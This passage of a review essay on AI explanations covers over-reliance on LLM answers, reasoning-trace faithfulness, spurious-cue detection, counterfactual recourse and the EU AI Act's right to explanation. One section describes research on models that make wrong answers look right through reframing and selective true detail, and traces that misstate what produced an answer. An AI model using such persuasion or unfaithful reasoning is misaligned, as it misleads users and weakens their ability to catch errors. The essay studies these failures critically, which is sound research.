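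When Theta's answer was wrong, an explanation reduced the share of people who said they would probably ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. This supports Nguyen's worry that a feeling of clarity makes people stop inquiring too early, although the participants were only predicting what they would do.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

ChatGPT wrote Theta's explanations after the researchers told it which answer to defend. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani and colleagues found that models asked to explain a wrong answer can make it look right, both to people and to other language models acting as judges. They call this "adversarial helpfulness".

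Two common strategies were to reframe the question and to present details selectively. A model that has to defend "Sydney" as the capital of Australia could take "capital" to mean the leading city, then describe Sydney's population, harbour and banks. Every detail might be true, and a reader who checked each one would then find nothing wrong.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found models' own explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. They also cite Fan and colleagues for the point that this persuasiveness may make people worse at detecting errors.

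Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might give a good explanation for a wrong answer. First, developers train models partly on which responses people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, a model writes its response piece by piece, so once it has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports that answer. The researchers didn't test either idea.

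Telling a model to defend a wrong answer doesn't show how often people see such explanations in ordinary use. But Kim and colleagues say the explanations they got this way were similar to what ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked the question.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources helped more than explanations did. Compared with the answer alone, they made people accept more of Theta's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that support is useful when it lets people check the answer. With sources, people spent about 30 seconds longer on wrong answers and about 11 seconds longer on right ones, perhaps because they were trying to resolve a conflict. In their comments, 45 people said they rejected an answer when a source contradicted it.

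However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Some said that having links made an answer more credible, which is risky if the links are bad. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so the results may not hold for a system that invents its sources.

Explanations also partly undid the benefit of sources. People accepted 68.2% of wrong answers when they had only sources, and 76.9% when they had an explanation too.

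Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the mistake. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, for example, Theta answered "yes", but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

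The contradictions arose by chance, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. An earlier, smaller study by Chenglei Si and colleagues also found that inconsistent explanations reduced over-reliance. People still accepted about seven in ten of the answers that Theta's own explanations contradicted, although each explanation was only a paragraph long and required no special knowledge.

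### An exam with five kinds of help

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati used problems that participants were unlikely to solve themselves, so that they would have to rely on whatever help they got. The maths, physics and chemistry problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, and the participants had finished high school. Each participant judged whether a language model, DeepSeek R1, had answered each of eight problems correctly, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

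There were five groups of 25 people. All of them saw each problem and R1's answer, and four groups also saw one of these:

- R1's reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace
- an argument that the answer was correct
- arguments for and against the answer

Other models wrote the summaries and the arguments. In the table, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. "Rated helpful" is the share of responses in which people said the text helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

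| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgments | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

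In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. This contradicts their claim that traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased" false trust compared with no explanation. They acknowledge the result in a footnote and suggest that people without expertise can't judge a bare answer.

False trust is also a confusing measure, because it can fall even if people catch no more mistakes. Suppose people judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. At the rates in the table, people who read traces would accept 75 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so 42% of the answers they accepted would be wrong (54 of 129). People who saw only the answer would accept 60 right and 54 wrong, so 47% would be wrong (54 of 114). The traces reduced false trust by leading people to accept more right answers, while they accepted wrong ones about as often.

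How often people accepted wrong answers is therefore a better measure of whether an explanation misled them. On this measure, only the one-sided argument did worse than no explanation, and the arguments for and against did best. The researchers say that only the arguments for and against made people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summaries did that too. They also say that traces made people more likely to accept answers regardless of whether they were correct. The table doesn't show this, and traces and the arguments for and against tied for the most correct judgments.

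All of these differences are uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 46.9% and 54.2% comes to about seven judgments. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

The study also doesn't compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. The researchers didn't test whether R1's traces accurately reported what produced its answers, and the model that wrote the arguments had no access to R1's calculations, though its arguments may sometimes have matched them by chance. A 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues comes closer to this comparison. According to Palod and colleagues, its participants found responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as responses with genuine ones when they saw only one kind.

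### Arguments for and against an answer

Asking for both sides resembles Hirt and Markman's remedy of explaining more than one outcome. Palod and colleagues compare it to academic peer review, where reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides whether to accept it. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a medical system could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They would also like several models to argue for different views.

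An example from the exam study shows how this could help. R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly. The argument for its answer worked through the solution, but the argument against it only listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a quantity. A careful reader could notice that none of these mistakes appeared in the solution. The study didn't test whether participants noticed such things.

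The benefit of seeing both arguments may depend on what people already know. When participants thought they could solve a problem given more time, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly with both arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. When they couldn't solve it, the figures were 56.7% and 46.7%, though they did slightly better with traces (58.9%). When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did worse with both arguments (61.5%) than with the answer alone (80.0%). Some of these groups contain few judgments, so these figures are even less reliable than the overall ones.

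Arguing against every answer could also do harm if most answers are right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the exam study. They would judge 66% of answers correctly when shown arguments for and against each answer, and 72% when shown traces. If they accepted every answer, they would be right 90% of the time. In practice, people would probably learn to trust a more accurate model, but constant objections would make that harder.

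### What people find helpful and clear

The one-sided arguments led people to accept the largest number of wrong answers, and people rated these arguments helpful most often. In 83.0% of responses, people said the argument helped them understand how R1 had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument. They said this about only 56.5% of the traces, which R1 had written before answering.

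People judged answers more accurately when they rated the trace unhelpful (67% correct) than when they rated it helpful (56%). They also accepted fewer of the answers, 36% compared with 87%. Perhaps their dissatisfaction came from noticing something wrong with some of the bad traces. The pattern was the opposite for arguments for and against, where people judged 64% of answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 51% when they didn't.

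Traces may get low ratings because they are hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the traces that are best for training models are also the ones people find clear. They used questions about events that overlap in time, such as where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University. The model receives a list of facts, including that he was at the university from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum.

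The researchers trained four small language models on several kinds of trace, including R1's traces, summaries of them, and post-hoc explanations of R1's answers. They also used short, correct traces, built by a program, that stated how the two events overlapped and quoted the relevant fact. R1's traces produced the most accurate answers in three of the four models, and the program's traces were among the least effective.

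Readers had the opposite preference. Four groups of 25 people each read one kind of trace and rated it on five-point scales:

| Statement or question | R1's traces | Summaries | Post-hoc explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People also gave R1's traces the lowest ratings for faithfulness, which the researchers used to mean agreeing with the supplied facts and having no gaps. Readers can't tell from either quality whether a trace describes what produced the answer.

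Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve the model and write separate explanations for users. Those explanations would be easier to read, but the one-sided arguments in the exam study were separate explanations too, so developers would also need to test whether their explanations help people catch mistakes. Bhambri and colleagues measured how clear people found the traces but not how well people judged the answers.

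### Which sentences in a trace mattered

A reasoning trace can fail to show how a model worked out its answer, even when a reader feels that it does. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained a small model on wrong traces paired with right answers, then asked it about Hasratyan's employers. In its trace, the model cited a job at Royal Air Force College Cranwell in 1959, but it correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia. When the researchers trained models on correct traces instead, correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of the test problems. They chose this training to separate traces from answers, so the results don't show how often one is right and the other wrong in commercial models.

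Even when the sentences in a trace do affect what follows, readers may misjudge which ones matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with traces from R1 and another model, Qwen3, for simple school maths problems:

1. They chose a target sentence in the trace.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence, left the others in place and had the model write the target sentence again.
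3. If its meaning changed, they concluded that the deleted sentence had mattered to it.

The 80 participants, all with university degrees, then saw a target sentence and four earlier ones, and had to choose which of the four had mattered to the target. Over 50 questions they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People who had studied science or technology did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, their choice was right only about 40% of the time.

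In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered to it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model instead began a sentence about what to find first. A reader might naturally choose the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres.

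Levy and colleagues may go too far in concluding that people fundamentally misunderstand how models use these texts. Deleting the sentence about 60 metres makes no difference because the figure is also in the question, so a reader who chose that sentence could still be right about where the number came from. Tests that delete words from a film review have the same problem when two words have the same effect. A deletion may also change the next sentence without changing the final answer.

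People also scored higher on R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%, which is worse than guessing). This suggests that some traces are easier to interpret than others, but each model had only about 25 questions, so part of the difference may come from the particular questions.

Levy and colleagues asked people to predict how a small edit to a trace would change one sentence. Mayne and colleagues used a broader test, predicting a model's answers to related questions, but only language models made the predictions. Researchers could run the broader test with people, show the explanation to only half of them, and calculate the normalised gain.

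Explanations that persuade people to accept wrong answers could still do well on this test, since even another model's explanation provided most of the gain in Mayne and colleagues' study. The one-sided arguments in the exam study made people worse at noticing when R1 was wrong, but they might have helped people predict R1's answers to similar problems.

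## Explanations for learning from AI, finding its faults and contesting its decisions

People other than the loan officer might also want an explanation of Dana's score. A trainee may want to learn to judge applications herself, an engineer may want to know whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, and Dana wants a different decision. Each needs a different test of whether the explanation helped. For the trainee, the test is how well she judges the next application without the model.

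### What people can do without the system

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran this kind of test with questions about food. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of some nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados are high in fat, and each fact came up three times. The first question measured what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third measured what they had learned.

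The help came from a simulated AI system called the Meal Assistant. In the first experiment, it recommended a meal and explained why. In the second, people chose a meal before they saw the recommendation and explanation, and could then change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation ("Avocados are a significant source of fat") and had to work out which meal it supported.

For some facts, the same people got no AI help. They either found out only whether they were right, or found that out and then read the explanation. The table shows average improvement since the first question as a share of the possible improvement, like Mayne and colleagues' normalised gain. (If a person got worse, the researchers divided the fall by the starting score.)

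| AI help | People | Improvement with AI help | Learned from AI help | Learned from "right" or "wrong" only | Learned from explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers while they had it. But only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than being told whether their answers were right, and a replication with new participants had the same result. Gajos and Mamykina think people learned because they had to use the explanation to reach an answer, which resembles self-explaining. They cite a similar finding that people learned more about their surroundings when their map had no arrows telling them where to turn.

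Answering first also reduced over-reliance in Buçinca's experiment on meals, so a design that helps people resist wrong advice doesn't necessarily help them learn from right advice.

These results have some limits. The three kinds of AI help were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is indirect. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others, which may have affected what people read. The Meal Assistant was always right, and the final question came within minutes. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone (0.388) than people who don't (0.255).

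Explanations can also teach people who are shown the answer. In 2023 Harsh Kumar and colleagues gave about 1,200 people maths problems to practise on, then tested them on new ones. People who read a language model's explanations did better than those who saw only the correct answers. The benefit was largest for those who tried the problems first.

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, others with a version that gave hints designed by teachers and avoided giving away the answer, and the rest had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, though they didn't think they had learned less. The tutoring version did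 no clear harm.

Another 2025 trial was more favourable. Greg Kestin and colleagues found that 194 Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active class on the same material. But both trials tested whole tutoring systems, which differ from the alternatives in many ways besides their explanations.

Scientists, like these students, may misjudge how much they have learned. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI tools could lead researchers to believe they understand more than they do. For example, a biologist using a model that predicts which drugs will work might feel that she understands the disease. She might also believe she is considering every hypothesis when she is considering only those that suit the tool.

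Their warning rests on earlier research about human thinking, such as work on the illusion of explanatory depth, not on an experiment with scientists. Scientists have also long used instruments and statistics they couldn't build or derive themselves. The biologist could test herself by predicting, without the model, what would happen if she changed one part of the drug.

### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

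A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in a model's training data but has nothing to do with the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite a hip-fracture detection model that relied on the type of scanner. Such a model might do well at the hospital that supplied the data and badly elsewhere.

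An early experiment suggested that explanations could expose such faults. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, trained a model to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood on snow. They showed its answers to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

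Later results were less encouraging. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a model on pictures with every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When they removed the animals, the model still classified 97% of the pictures correctly. The saliency methods they tested did highlight the background.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models that identify dog breeds. Participants saw pictures, the model's answers and saliency maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend selling the model. With two of the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With the third kind, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on the background highlighted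 the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

The 2022 study tested whether people need to know what to look for. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, also judged dog-breed models. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings on the same scale:

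| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much an output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. The faulty model's median rating fell below the middle of the scale only among people who had both a warning and concept scores. A user has to suspect that stripes matter before she can ask for a stripe score, so this method is least useful for faults that nobody has thought of.

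Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods were effective without a warning, which seems slightly harsh. Among people who got no warning, those who saw saliency maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while those who saw no explanation rated it no lower. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, though not enough to make people reject the model.

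Saliency maps can also raise false alarms. The researchers added a hospital tag to X-rays and a similar tag to pictures of dogs, then measured how closely gradient maps resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag (1 would be identical). For dogs, the similarity was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it ignored the tag. For X-rays of hands, it was 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore conclude very little, even though simple gradients had passed the earlier test of scrambling a model's weights. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps did not reveal it well, even if the researchers knew what to look for.

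*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes these conclusions. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown cues, and argues that some of them may. Both positions can be right if an explanation contains evidence of a fault but people fail to notice that evidence. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also cautions that results from such tests might not transfer to real situations, because researchers usually plant one obvious fault, whereas a real model may have several subtle ones.

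The 2026 clothing experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues shows why accuracy tests can also miss these faults. As the misleading clue became more reliable in training, the models became more accurate on test pictures containing the same clue and less accurate when the clue was random. A developer who tested the models only on data like the training data would have thought they were improving.

The experiment also suggests that training a model on pictures that show only the clothing is a better remedy than training it to produce sensible maps. When the clue was random, training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, much more than correcting the maps did. Correcting the maps could even make an engineer's job harder, because the maps would look right while the model still used the clue.

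An engineer can still use explanations to find cues that a model may be wrongly relying on. If a map highlights a hospital tag, she can remove the tag from some X-rays, add it to others and see whether the model's answers change. This test protects her from false alarms, but she will still miss any cue that neither the maps nor her own experience leads her to test.

### What would have changed the decision

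A counterfactual explanation describes how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to be different, such as *"Had your income been €3,000 higher, we would have granted the loan."* In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such explanations to help them understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. A bank can find counterfactuals by trying different inputs, so it doesn't have to reveal or even understand the model's calculations.

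A counterfactual explanation describes a change to some inputs, with the others held constant, that would reverse the decision. Ideally it describes the smallest such change, but which change is smallest depends on how we compare a change in income with a missed payment. Dana, who was 29 points short, would have needed to fix both her card balances and her missed payments.

Other counterfactuals are also true of Dana. Suppose each extra €1,000 of income adds one point. Then the bank could truthfully tell her, "Had your income been €29,000 higher, we would have granted the loan." This statement would be faithful to the model, but it would bring back the misleading story about her low income. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would make it harder to mislead them this way, though the bank would still choose which ones to include.

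A counterfactual can also be true and still be bad advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that adds an applicant's salary to five times her savings and lends if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, so the bank refuses her. Two counterfactuals are true:

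- With a salary of $100,000 and the same savings, she would have got the loan.
- With savings of $30,000 and the same salary, she would have got the loan.

But suppose that people like her save 30% of any extra salary. If her salary rises by $10,000, her savings rise by $3,000, and her score becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The raise in the first counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as she needs.

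Advice can also fail completely. Suppose Omar applies for a loan and scores 590 at a bank that requires 600. The bank's model adds 4 points for each €1,000 of income and 5 points for each year with the same employer. The bank tells him that he would have got the loan if he had earned €3,000 more, which is true because 590 + 12 = 602. He finds a new job that pays €3,000 more, but he loses 20 points for the four years he spent at his old one. When he applies again, he scores 582.

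What the bank said about its model was true, but the counterfactual assumed that his years of employment would stay the same, and changing jobs altered them. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making just the changes listed in a counterfactual is guaranteed to reverse the decision only if those changes don't affect any other input. They propose searching for the actions that take the least effort and would reverse the decision once their side effects are included.

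This requires knowing how the inputs affect each other in the applicant's life, which isn't part of the model. Their method for calculating the effects assumes a complete causal account with no hidden common causes, and a bank is unlikely to have one. But the bank could warn applicants about common side effects, such as losing points for a new job. It should also tell them how long the advice will stay valid, since a model update could make it outdated.

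### Grounds for a challenge

Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong, rather than accepting it and changing your circumstances. If Dana never missed the two payments, the explanation that mentions them shows her an error that she can prove with her bank statements. But correcting it would raise her score only to 585, so she could still be refused the loan. If the bank had mentioned only her income, she might never have discovered the error.

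Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to be interactive so that people can question a decision. Dana could then ask about her payments even if the first explanation left them out.

The EU AI Act contains a right to an explanation in Article 86. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, which reproduces the text, a person can ask for one if all of these are true:

- An organisation made a decision about her based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. (The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the right doesn't cover the listed systems for critical infrastructure.)
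- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation that used the system must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and lists exceptions under EU and national law. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, says the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

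Article 86 doesn't explicitly require the organisation to tell people what would have changed the decision, and it doesn't give them a right to a different decision.

The date from which the right applies is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. On 27 July 2026, amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says that most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the kind listed in Annex III. But the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which uses the amended text, places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, so the postponement may not cover it.

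On a narrow reading of the delay, then, the right has applied since August 2026. Others describe the delay more broadly. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the rules for Annex III systems apply from December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for the systems themselves. If the delay covers Article 86, someone refused a loan today can't yet use that right. She may still have rights under data protection law, as the Austrian phone customer did.

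### How much faithfulness each purpose needs

A person who wants to learn about a subject needs an explanation that is true of the subject, whether or not it is faithful to the system. The Meal Assistant was simulated, so its recommendations didn't come from a model's reasoning, but people still learned that avocados contain a lot of fat. This seems to be an exception to Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that the benefits of an explanation depend on its faithfulness. Faithfulness does matter if the person wants to learn what the system has found. If a model detects a disease that radiologists miss, a radiologist can learn its method only from an explanation of what the model actually uses.

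Finding a model's faults requires a more faithful explanation. The explanation has to include bad reasons as well as good ones, and influences the engineer wouldn't think to ask about. One faithful report that the model relies on a hospital tag is enough to reveal a fault, so the explanation doesn't have to describe the whole model. Showing that a model has no faults of this kind is much harder, because a faithful explanation of 1,000 decisions may leave out whatever will go wrong in the next one.

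When an applicant wants to know what to change, the explanation only has to be accurate for similar applicants. But the applicant also needs facts about the world that even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model wouldn't contain. Omar, for example, would need to know how a new job would affect his other inputs.

To contest a decision, an applicant needs to know which information about her the system used and how it affected the result. A summary that is faithful for most applicants isn't good enough if it leaves out a mistake in her own file.
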